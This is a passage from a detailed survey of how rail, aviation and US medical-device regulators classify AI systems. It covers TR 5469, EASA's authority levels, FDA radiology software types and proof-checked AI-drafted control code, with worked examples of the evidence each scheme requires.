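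Deutsche Bahn had a similar experience with a robot that photographs the undersides of trains to find defects. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2025) reports that a review of rulebooks from several industries found none that covered the whole task. The company and a research institute therefore derived their own requirements, in twelve groups ranging from image quality to monitoring.

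Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues from the train maker Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They describe TR 5469 as interim guidance and argue that the usual accuracy of AI models, 80 to 99 percent, falls short of what SILs require. Accuracy is hard to compare with SIL requirements, however, because it is measured per decision, while their SIL table gives failures per hour. In safe.trAIn, detecting 99 percent of obstacles would be enough because dangerous obstacles are so rare that a train that met one a year would miss about one per century.

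### The unfinished successor

ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 as a successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469. They began it as a single document, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that they deleted that project on 6 May 2024. They registered a new first part the same day. The series now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

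The series was unfinished in late 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

The first part is to contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, says developers should use these together with applicable functional safety standards. The published descriptions mention properties, methods and architectures but neither usage levels nor technology classes, so it is unclear whether the successor will keep the scheme. If it does, the part with examples could include worked cases for class II networks at levels other than A1, which Annex B lacks.

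## Aviation classes based on capability and on the human role

*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, 2021) groups AI systems by what they do on an aircraft. EASA, the European aviation regulator, groups them by how much authority they leave to the person using them. Connecting a camera-based landing aid to an autopilot changes the pilot's job but not what the camera system can do, so it could change the system's class under EASA's scheme but not under the paper's.

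### Nineteen applications in six domains

Schweiger and colleagues began with six capabilities: perception, language processing, reasoning, planning, control and data analysis. They looked for uses of each on aircraft. For example, perception might be used to spot traffic that carries no transponder, and reasoning to help a pilot choose an airport after an engine failure. They then arranged 19 applications in six domains. Two of the domains, language processing and flight controls, match capabilities on the original list.

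| Domain | Applications | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight automation | Fully autonomous flight, sense-and-avoid, visual navigation, partial task automation, adaptive pilot assistant, rule-based pilot assistant | Catastrophic, except for the two assistants (no safety effect) |
| Flight controls | Adaptive controller, efficient controller | Catastrophic |
| Language processing | Autonomous handling of air traffic control calls, assistance with calls, cockpit voice control, audio advice, voice control for passengers | From no safety effect to catastrophic |
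| Cyber-security | Anomaly detection, autonomous countermeasures | No safety effect |
| Predictive maintenance | Predictors that keep learning, pre-trained predictors | No safety effect |
| Development assistants | Qualified tools, unqualified support | Catastrophic for qualified tools, otherwise no safety effect |

They also rated each application's autonomy, technical maturity and demand, and noted whether it learns in service and whether it needs certification. They saw the most urgent demand in sense-and-avoid for unmanned aircraft, because no conventional technology seemed good enough. They rated the maturity of that application at only 3 out of 9.

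A system's domain is a poor guide to how much evidence the system needs. Language processing, for example, includes both a system that takes passengers' film requests and one that handles air traffic control calls by itself. It is also hard to accept that autonomous countermeasures against cyber-attacks are rated as having no effect on safety, since a countermeasure that wrongly shut down a healthy flight computer plausibly would have one.

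A landing aid that only advises the pilot has no obvious place in the table. Runway detection comes under visual navigation, which the researchers rate as highly autonomous and catastrophic if it fails. The pilot assistants match the landing aid's role better, but one keeps learning in service and the other follows fixed rules, while the landing aid uses a frozen network.

### What made an application ready

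When the researchers assessed which applications were ready for certification, they set the six domains aside. They considered an application ready if it met any one of these conditions:

- A failure has no effect on safety.
- Testers can try every input and every internal state.
- A conventional monitor and backup can take over, and the designers have strictly separated them from the AI.

They saw no reason why even a network that learns in service could not fly under the last condition. Small networks that engineers could verify formally, such as control laws, were almost ready, though nobody had yet certified one. Image and speech systems without a monitor and backup were not ready, because nobody can test or meaningfully restrict all their inputs.

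Visual navigation can therefore be ready for use on one aircraft but not on another. When Airbus demonstrated camera-guided take-offs, it had safety pilots on board and a radio-based instrument landing system as a backup. The same network would not have the landing system as a backup at an airfield without radio equipment.

The backup also has to suit the phase of flight. In a simulated taxiing system, the monitor had to slow or stop the aircraft when the network couldn't process its images in time. An aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway but not in the air. Schweiger and colleagues therefore rule out this approach for functions that have to keep working after a fault.

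### EASA's levels of authority

EASA bases its scheme on four stages of human work that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, turns these stages into levels. A draft third issue, published in June 2026, adds a level 0, which EASA (2026) describes in a conference paper. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, the draft keeps the other sublevels.

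| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the system |
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information for the person | Makes every decision |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the person choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, in tasks that the designers fixed in advance | Can check every decision and override every action |
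| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and can exchange tasks with the person | Shares awareness of the situation and can intervene in every action |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | Can step in when an alert makes it necessary |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts | Plays no part |

A system keeps one level throughout its service, set by its highest capability. For example, a landing aid that advises in cruise and steers on final approach has the level required for steering. Developers who are unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

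The boundaries are not always clear. In the concept paper's overview, the user carries out every action at level 1, but the paper's detailed guidance allows a level 1 system to sometimes act automatically.

Carmakers use a similar scale, SAE International's J3016. At levels 0 to 2 a person is driving and has to supervise constantly, even at level 2, where the car both steers and controls its speed. At level 3 the car drives, but the person must take over on request. At level 4 the person doesn't have to take over, but the car can drive itself only in limited conditions. At level 5 it can do so in all conditions.

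Schweiger and colleagues matched this scale to a 2021 version of EASA's levels, pairing driving level 0 with 1A, level 2 with EASA's level 2, and level 5 with 3B. The match is imperfect. For example, automatic emergency braking is classed as driving level 0 because it assists only for a moment, but it looks more like 2A than 1A under EASA's current definitions because it brakes without waiting for the driver's decision.

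Neither scale measures danger. Emergency braking that triggers for no reason on a motorway could kill someone, while a driverless shuttle at walking pace might do little harm despite its much higher level.

### How level and criticality select the objectives

For this reason, EASA combines its AI levels with the design assurance levels that aviation already uses. The 2024 concept paper contains 130 objectives, and developers check each one against both scales:

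1. The AI level determines whether the objective applies. Some apply from 1A upwards, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B.
2. The assurance level determines how strictly it applies. The developer may have to meet it, meet it with independent checking, or decide whether to meet it at all.

Many of the objectives belong to learning assurance, EASA's replacement for the parts of software assurance that don't suit networks. These objectives cover the training data, the training process and the finished network. One requires a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much performance may deteriorate on data the network has not seen. Another requires stability tests across the whole operational design domain.

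The explainability objectives serve two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need recorded data and measures of the network's confidence. A pilot needs an explanation that is clear, relevant and early enough to use. The human factors objectives cover matters such as detecting a pilot's errors, resolving misunderstandings in speech and reallocating tasks.

EASA considers the AI level "rather independent" of criticality, so a system at 1A can still be safety-critical. At first, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled examples only up to assurance level C, and those trained without labels only up to level D. Methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at higher levels don't exist yet.

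For now, EASA also refuses to lower the assurance level of components inside the AI part of a system. This could rule out the proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues to lower a runway-sign reader from level C to level D by adding a dissimilar second component.

### Visual landing guidance in two roles

One of EASA's worked examples is a system from the company Daedalean for landing light aircraft on hard runways in clear daylight. A camera on the nose takes 512 by 512 pixel images, and a neural network finds the runway in them. Conventional software then tracks the runway and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The pilot sees the result on a display, much like the guidance from a radio landing system.

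EASA classifies this adviser as 1A because it supplies information without suggesting an action. But one of the adviser's listed functions is to signal when the pilot should abort a landing. Choosing between landing and going around is a decision, so another assessor could reasonably choose 1B.

Even when it only advises, the system can contribute to failures that EASA rates as hazardous, the category just below catastrophic. On a large airliner, a function with such failures would normally need assurance level B, which EASA doesn't yet accept for neural networks. Rules for the lightest aircraft can allow level C. A system with little authority can therefore be close to or beyond the criticality limit.

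If the autopilot follows the guidance, EASA expects more severe failures and a new classification, probably level 2 or higher. Even with the same network, the system fits 2A if the pilot watches the approach and can override the system at any time, but 3A if the pilot does something else until an alert sounds.

A developer might argue for keeping Level 1A, because the classification excludes tasks that belong to conventional subsystems, and a conventional autopilot does the steering. But EASA warns against dividing a system into small functions and requires assuming the higher level when in doubt. Both count against this argument.

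The wording of the objectives gives a fair idea of what the new role changes:

| Objective | Effect of linking the guidance to an autopilot |
|---|---|
| Divide the tasks between pilot and system | Changes: the pilot now monitors instead of steering |
| Assess the hazards | Changes: the assessment has to include wrong steering |
| Justify the AI level | Changes: 1A no longer fits |
| Collect images that cover the operational design domain | Same, if the aircraft uses the same runways in the same conditions |
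| Bound the error on unseen images | Same objective, but the autopilot may need a tighter bound |
| Test stability and robustness | Same objective, with limits that suit the autopilot |
| Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence | Same objective, but a warning may now have to disconnect the autopilot |
| Explain outputs to the pilot | Changes: the pilot has to judge an action in time to override it |
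| Ask the pilot to cross-check decisions where procedures require it | Becomes relevant if the system takes such decisions |
| Share awareness and reallocate tasks | Not needed at 2A, but central to 2B |

Most of the learning assurance objectives stay the same, but the old evidence may no longer be enough. A pilot can ignore a displayed position that jumps by ten metres for one image, but an autopilot might react to it, which would change the aircraft's path and the next image. The developer therefore needs closed-loop tests of the camera system, autopilot and aircraft together, and tests on a fixed set of images cannot replace them.

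The visual navigation entry in Schweiger's table is already based on high autonomy and catastrophic failures, so it describes an automatic landing system better than an adviser. EASA's levels reflect the change in the pilot's role, but the hazard assessment and the autopilot's tolerances determine how accurate the network has to be.

### How often people catch automation's mistakes

Schweiger and colleagues expect certification to take more effort as autonomy rises, so a system monitored by a pilot would seem to need less evidence than an unmonitored one. An assessor can reflect this in the hazard analysis by assuming that the pilot will notice a wrong output, which lowers the severity of the failure and perhaps the assurance level.

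Experiments give little support for a large reduction. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine instruments. They caught about 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when its reliability varied. In a separate test without the other tasks, they caught most failures.

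Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students with an automated aid responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid responded to 97 percent. Students followed the aid's wrong advice about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

A short calculation shows how much such supervision is worth. Let *e* be the rate of dangerous network errors and *c* the share that the pilot catches in time. The rate of errors that get through is

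*e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose the network makes one dangerous error in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots catch 33 percent of these errors, one gets through about every 150,000 hours. If they catch 82 percent, one gets through about every 560,000. On large aircraft, regulators accept a major failure about once in 100,000 hours, a hazardous failure once in 10 million and a catastrophic failure once in a billion. Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before, so pilots would have to catch 99 percent of the network's errors for it to meet the next limit.

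These catch rates don't transfer directly to a cockpit, because the volunteers and students were not airline pilots and the automation failed far more often than a certified system would. Training could raise the rates, but Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that professional pilots in a simulator also missed about 55 percent of automation failures. Pilots might catch even fewer failures of a very reliable network, since most would never have seen it fail.

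A pilot using the landing adviser is already looking at the runway in daylight and can compare it with the display, but some errors are hard to see. If the guidance gave a 2-degree approach instead of 3 degrees, an aircraft one kilometre from its touchdown point would be 35 metres up instead of 52. A developer who wants credit for the pilot's supervision should measure how often and how soon pilots notice such an error.

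EASA's 2026 conference paper similarly warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic. EASA's 2024 objectives go further by requiring developers to ensure that a system carries no risk of over-reliance. Judging by the experiments, no developer could meet that requirement literally. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors, where designers could at least test for it.

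### The European proposals in late 2026

EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft third issue of its concept paper until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to level 3, to reinforcement learning, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. The 2024 issue covered only levels 1 and 2, and only frozen networks.

At level 3, a person may be far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two substitutes for constant supervision: remote oversight, in which a person steps in after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system supervises. Delegation avoids the problem of an inattentive person, but the separate system then needs its own evidence. Schweiger and colleagues had already pointed out that using AI as a monitor only moves the certification problem to another component.

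The essay also reports a new allowance under which systems that make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. A landing adviser might qualify if it prevented more accidents than it caused. Its developer would have to show this, which could take a lot of data because landing accidents are rare.

Concept papers are guidance, and EASA is writing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says these specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act and are meant to allow AI in more areas of aviation later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems, and that a second proposal was due in 2026. EASA's *Artificial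 intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, bases the work on the 2024 concept paper, which has no objectives for level 3.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes the operational design domain central but gives no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a standard table for doing so. For the landing system, such a table might list ranges for altitude, distance to the runway, weather and image brightness.

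The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the scale. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it insists that people must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could appear to give AI operational authority. Level 2B gives a system partial authority, and level 3 gives it more.

The FAA has not adopted EASA's levels. Its roadmap separates networks that stay fixed from those that keep learning, and calls for more rigour where the risk is higher. It also advises against personifying AI, which is somewhat at odds with EASA's idea of a system as a teammate. EASA acknowledges that such systems have no real awareness of a situation and says it uses the term "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading.

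The disagreement affects the human factors work more than the evidence about the network. EASA's landing system example draws on an FAA report about the same system, including its flight tests and data. A developer seeking approval from both regulators could reuse much of that evidence, but only EASA would require a justified AI level and its associated objectives.

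## Types of radiology software in United States device law

United States device law makes application classes binding for software that analyses X-rays and other medical scans, whereas TR 5469 and EASA's concept papers are guidance. The law sorts these programs into types by what they do for the clinician and requires specific tests for each type. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, so the scheme has a record of use that the aviation and industrial proposals lack.

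### Four types and their tests

The FDA places medical devices in three classes by risk, which are unrelated to the technology classes in TR 5469. The radiology types discussed here are all in class II, so each device must meet special controls, which are requirements written for its type. Developers usually apply through a 510(k) submission, in which they must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

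A new product that matches no existing type goes into class III, the strictest class, by default. Its developer can then ask the FDA to create a new class II type for it through the De Novo route. This is a good way to handle systems that fit no existing category, although the list of types keeps growing.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines four types of radiology software. One type detects findings, another characterises them, a third does both, and a fourth speeds up urgent cases. In this section, "readers" are the clinicians who interpret the images.

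| Type | What the software does | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (892.2070) | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with the software |
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Readers perform better with it; how accurate it is alone |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other findings | Readers perform better with it; how accurate it is alone, including at locating findings |
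| Triage (892.2080) | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Triage is effective, for example because review happens sooner; how accurate the software is alone |

The regulations are less definite about how to show that readers improve. For detection software, and for software that both detects and diagnoses, they list standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable". In a reader study, clinicians interpret images with and without the software. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, advises makers of diagnosis software to perform both standalone tests and a reader study. It describes the requirements for detection software as comparable.

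None of the four regulations sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum improvement. They require enough test cases from important groups of patients to calculate the software's performance for each group with a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance), but they don't limit how wide the interval may be. If a test set includes 15 patients from some group who have the disease, and the software finds 13 of them, its sensitivity for that group is 87 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 98, which is so wide that the result would give a hospital very little information.

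The types also limit what the software may do. Triage software must not mark a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and every scan must still be read as usual.

### ContaCT, a triage product

ContaCT, from Viz.ai, was the first triage product. It looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, which cause strokes that doctors can treat if they act quickly. The FDA authorised it in February 2018. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, reproduces the decision summary.

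The software receives a copy of each CT angiogram, a scan taken with dye in the blood vessels. It traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends. If the length is less than 60 millimetres, it alerts a stroke specialist, who can preview the scan on a phone. A radiologist still reads the scan as usual.

Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 past scans from two American sites, about half of which showed a blockage. Neuroradiologists decided the right answer for each scan, and an additional one settled disagreements. Two results describe how accurate the software was:

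- Its sensitivity, the share of blockages it flagged, was 87.8 percent (95 percent interval 81.2 to 92.5).
- Its specificity, the share of scans without a blockage that it left alone, was 89.6 percent (83.7 to 93.9).

The FDA compared these results with goals set in advance, but blacked out the goals in the published summary. Innolitics reports goals of at least 80 percent on both measures for a later Viz.ai product that looks for bleeding in the brain. That product reached 93 and 90 percent.

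Blockages are likely to be rarer in clinical use than in the test, so a larger share of alerts will be false. If 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a blockage, ContaCT would flag 88 of those 100. It would also flag about 94 of the other 900 scans, so slightly more than half of its alerts would be false.

The other main result was that ContaCT usually alerted the specialist sooner. Radiologists had recorded when they notified the specialist in only 85 of the 300 reports, and 44 of those cases were blockages that ContaCT also found. On average, the specialist was notified 58.7 minutes after the scan in normal practice, while ContaCT sent its alert after 7.3 minutes. The alert came first in 42 of the 44 cases.

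This comparison leaves out the blockages ContaCT missed. If the software saved no time on those, the average saving over all blockages would be about 45 minutes instead of 51. The FDA acknowledged that using only cases with recorded times might bias the result, but judged the difference too large for this to matter, which seems reasonable. A more serious limitation is that the study measured when the software sent an alert, even though an alert saves time only if someone reads it.

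Viz.ai did no reader study because the software gives no diagnostic output beyond the alert. The FDA reasoned that a missed blockage leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, since a radiologist still reads the scan, and that a false alert takes only a little of a specialist's time.

This reasoning depends on radiologists working as they did before. The FDA's list of risks includes other patients' scans losing priority and clinicians using the alert as a diagnosis. The FDA relies on the required testing and on labelling to address both. But the study did not observe clinicians using ContaCT, and the automation experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that a warning label is enough. A radiologist who comes to expect an alert for every blockage might take longer to open a scan without one.

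### OsteoDetect, a detection and diagnosis product

OsteoDetect, the first product of the combined type, looks for breaks in the forearm near the wrist. Its makers had to test both the software alone and clinicians using it. Innolitics lists a standalone test on 1,000 wrist X-rays, half of them side views, and a reader study with 200 cases. Each study used past images from a single site. In the reader study, every clinician read every case both with and without the software.

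Three hand surgeons decided the correct answers by majority vote. According to results on Innolitics, the software raised readers' sensitivity from 74.7 to 80.3 percent and their specificity from 88.9 to 91.4 percent. At these rates, readers using the software would find about 80 of 100 broken wrists instead of 75, and would wrongly report fractures in about 9 of 100 intact wrists instead of 11.

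The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen broken wrist a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen intact one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. OsteoDetect raised readers' AUC by 0.049 (95 percent confidence interval 0.019 to 0.080), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance but could be small.

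No one could have predicted this gain from the software's standalone accuracy. Suppose readers find 75 of 100 fractures and the software marks 20 of the 25 they miss. If readers accept every correct mark, they find 95. If they dismiss half of the correct marks, they find 85, and if they also stop looking where the software has marked nothing, they may miss some of the original 75. Only a study of readers using the software can show which of these outcomes occurs.

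Other products have also shown modest gains. Innolitics reports that, for one product that analyses MRI scans, readers' average AUC was 0.629 without the software and 0.671 with it. This increase meets the regulation's requirement for improvement, even though readers using the software still performed poorly on those cases.

Reader studies have their own weakness, because clinicians reading old images know that their answers will not affect a patient and may be more attentive than on an ordinary night shift. But a reader study tests clinician and software together, which is closer to how a hospital would use the software.

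### One network, two bodies of evidence

A company might train a network to outline bleeding in brain scans. If the product hid the outline and only sent alerts, it would be triage software, and the company would need to show its accuracy and its effect on waiting times. The same network would be detection software if the product displayed the outline to the radiologist, and the company would then have to show that radiologists read scans better with it.

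Sensitivity and specificity on a good set of scans could serve as evidence for a network whether it alerts staff to urgent patients or outlines findings for a radiologist. But faster alerts are not evidence that the outlines help radiologists, and a reader study does not show that anyone sees urgent patients sooner.

QuantX, a program for breast MRI, shows how a new claim can change a product's type. In May 2017 the FDA cleared a version that measured regions chosen by the user. This version counted as ordinary image-processing software (Innolitics lists it under section 892.2050). Two months later, a version that also scored lesions became the first diagnosis product. According to Innolitics, the main test of the second version was whether it improved readers' diagnosis of breast cancer. Both versions analysed the same kind of image, but the software differed because the score was new.

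Classifying by intended use has a clear advantage over some of EASA's levels, which depend on how much a pilot relies on a system. Anyone can see whether a program marks a location on the image, so two assessors should usually agree. It is less clear which diseases each type covers. RAPS lists a product that characterises abnormal brain tissue as an example of diagnosis software, although the regulation for that type concerns lesions suspicious of cancer.

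A developer can also choose an intended use that requires less evidence by having the software show the clinician less. The FDA's product code for triage software excludes any information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". However, a specialist who receives an alert about a suspected blockage can still infer what the software found, even without an arrow on the image. This could influence how the specialist reads the scan, but a triage developer doesn't have to measure that influence.

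### After clearance

Evidence from one or two sites may not hold elsewhere. *AI may aid fracture detection in osteoporotic patients* (Morton, 2022) describes a test of BoneView, a commercial fracture detector, at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Among osteoporosis patients with suspected spinal fractures, BoneView performed well on severe fractures but had low sensitivity for slight ones. Overall sensitivity can hide this gap because it depends on how many slight fractures the test set contains.

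Studies that follow patients forward in time would be more convincing than tests on old images. But the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the FDA in February 2026 that such trials remain relatively scarce for AI devices, and that most imaging models were trained only on past data.

Hospitals cannot rely on noticing software failures themselves. Carey reports the FDA's example of screening mammograms, where a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. Doctors discover many missed findings only later, or never.

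A drop in sensitivity is harder to detect at a small hospital. If ContaCT's sensitivity fell from 88 to 78 percent, a hospital with 100 blockages a year would see about 22 misses instead of 12, and could notice the change if it compared final diagnoses with the alert log. A hospital with 10 blockages would see about 2 misses instead of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the decline there would require pooling records from many hospitals.

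The FDA has not settled how to collect such evidence. In September 2025, it asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use (Malek, *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*).

### A proposal to skip the review

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt all four types from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to the American College of Radiology, the exemption would have let a company with one cleared product launch similar ones without a new submission, provided it monitored them in use. The proposal still treated triage separately, since a company with only a triage clearance could have used the exemption only for more triage software.

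The FDA denied the request to exempt radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency's reasons included variable performance between devices and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency considered itself legally unable to grant the exemption.

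In its refusal, the agency reported that over several years it had put every submission under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a similar product on the market. The holds suggest that having passed the required tests once is weak evidence that a company will do them properly the next time. They do not mean that the products were unsafe, since a developer may only have needed to supply a better analysis.

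The FDA also argued that much of the work for one medical use may not carry over to another, even for the same kind of software. Developers may need different clinical experts, different patients in the test set and a different way of establishing the right answer. For example, a biopsy can show whether a breast lesion is cancer, while a panel of surgeons had to decide whether a wrist was broken. A developer can therefore tell from the software's type what kind of study to do, but much of the study's design depends on the condition.

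### Planned changes to cleared software

The FDA recommended that the petitioners use a predetermined change control plan instead. In this plan, the developer describes future changes to the software and the tests that each new version must pass. After the FDA reviews the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission.

In June 2026, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* added a type for software with such a plan. The type covers programs that take measurements from images, a task that may include selecting a view or outlining an organ. Section 892.2055 of the eCFR requires developers to test the software on data independent of the training data and assess the risks of the planned changes. They must also give users a version history and the software's current performance.

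This approach would suit a network with monthly updates, like the runway-sign reader. The FAA expects assurance of each version, whereas the FDA can approve the procedure for testing later versions in advance. The evidence still depends on the quality of the tests in the plan, and test scans lose their independence if the developer reuses them for every version.

### Many findings and foundation models

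The early products each looked for one condition, but newer ones cover many. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared triage software for ten findings in September, after an earlier product for seven. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) describes a third product from the same company, which looks for problems as different as a perforated bowel and a broken tailbone. The FDA kept these products in the existing triage type.

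Each additional finding that software checks for adds another chance of a false alert. Suppose software checks for ten conditions with a specificity of 90 percent for each, and its errors are independent. Only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of healthy scans would have no alert, and moving the other 65 percent up the queue would hardly help anyone. Keeping false alerts down to 10 percent of healthy scans would require a specificity of about 99 percent for each condition. A developer could report good accuracy for each of the ten conditions and still have software that does not triage effectively, so the evidence has to cover the findings together. The a2z products may well meet this standard, but separate accuracy figures would not establish that they do.

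The FDA has treated a product built on a foundation model in the same way, although the technology is newer than OsteoDetect's. A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product, which performs the familiar task of marking suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The FDA cleared it as detection software in September.

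Software that drafts a whole radiology report is harder to classify because none of the four types was written for this task. It may describe any finding, including ones its developers never tested it on, and it may state that everything else looks normal. A clinician would have to check what the draft leaves out as well as what it includes. A study of how well readers find one kind of fracture would cover only a small part of the task.

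Two such products have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives developers closer contact with the agency but does not permit them to sell the product. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai announced the second in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Two months earlier, MedTech Dive had reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI (which produces new text or images) in a regulated way.

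In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the paper changes no policy and proposes assessing risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the second as how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it.

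These axes closely resemble EASA's combination of AI levels and assurance levels. They would also differ considerably from the radiology types, since they grade the danger of an output without specifying whether to measure accuracy, readers' performance or time. The paper deals with evidence separately. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a proposal to assess the software's competencies with benchmark tests and then confirm them in clinical use.

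The paper also considers letting the maker of a foundation model submit a file about it to the FDA, so that several device companies could refer to the same information. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

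## Systems built on general-purpose models

Most of the schemes so far deal with networks trained for one task. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do thousands of tasks without changing its weights. In radiology, a product built on such a model fitted an existing type because it performed one familiar task. Classification is harder when an organisation gives one model several tasks.

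Suppose a water company rents access to a language model and uses it in three ways at a treatment plant. Engineers use it to draft the code that stops a pump before a tank overflows. Control-room operators use it for advice about alarms. The company also runs it as an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. The agent reads sensor logs, orders parts and adjusts the chlorine dose.

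### Code that a proof checker verifies

Drafting the pump code is usage level B1 in ISO/IEC TR 5469, because AI helps to develop a function that acts automatically. That label does not tell the company what evidence to collect. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, classifies pieces of engineering work, called workflow units, instead of the application or the model. Writing the pump code is one unit, and deciding what the code must do is another. Each unit falls under one of five regimes:

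| Regime | Role of AI | What decides whether a result goes into use | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the result | A fixed, repeatable check | Every accepted result satisfies the written specification |
| B | Produces the result | A score, with a threshold set on labelled samples | The error rate among accepted results stays below a limit, with stated confidence |
| C | Drafts or advises | An authorised person | A named person accepted or produced the result |
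| D | None | An established conventional tool | The tool produced the result |
| E | None | Usually people | AI contributed nothing |

Engineers keep a conventional tool (regime D) if AI would add no value. Where AI may produce the result, they choose regime A if a sound check has already been written, B if a calibrated threshold exists, and C otherwise.

The pump code suits regime A. Suppose the tank is safe up to 4 metres. The specification for a level reading *L* might be

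for all *L*: *L* ≥ 4 ⇒ pump off

The language model writes the code together with a proof that it satisfies this formula. A proof checker rejects the code if any step of the proof fails. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model's reliability. A worse model would have more drafts rejected, which would slow the work without making the accepted code less safe. The company could also switch models without losing this evidence.

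The guarantee does depend on other conditions, which Tan calls obligations. Each needs one of four kinds of evidence:

- Proof is a mathematical demonstration, for example that the checker accepts only valid proofs.
- Empirical evidence is data with some statistical uncertainty, such as timings that show the check finishes quickly enough.
- Organisational evidence is a recorded decision by someone with authority, such as the chief engineer's approval of the specification.
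- Engineering evidence, such as reviews and tests, supports an assumption without proving it. The company would need this kind to argue that the 4-metre rule captures what the plant needs.

The specification is the weak point, and Tan stresses that approving it does not prove that it captures the real requirement. For example, if the level sensor gets stuck reading 3 metres, the code can satisfy the formula while the tank overflows.

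For work that recurs, Tan derives a condition under which the AI process beats the existing one. Let *a* be the share of jobs in which the checker accepts the AI's program. Let *q* be the share of those jobs that engineers would have got wrong, and *s* the share in which the program satisfies the specification but not the real requirement. If the company handles rejected jobs as well as before, the share of correct programs changes by

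*a*(*q* − *s*)

With *a* = 0.8, *q* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.005, the company gets 12 more correct programs per thousand. If *s* is 0.03, it gets 8 fewer, even though every accepted program has a valid proof.

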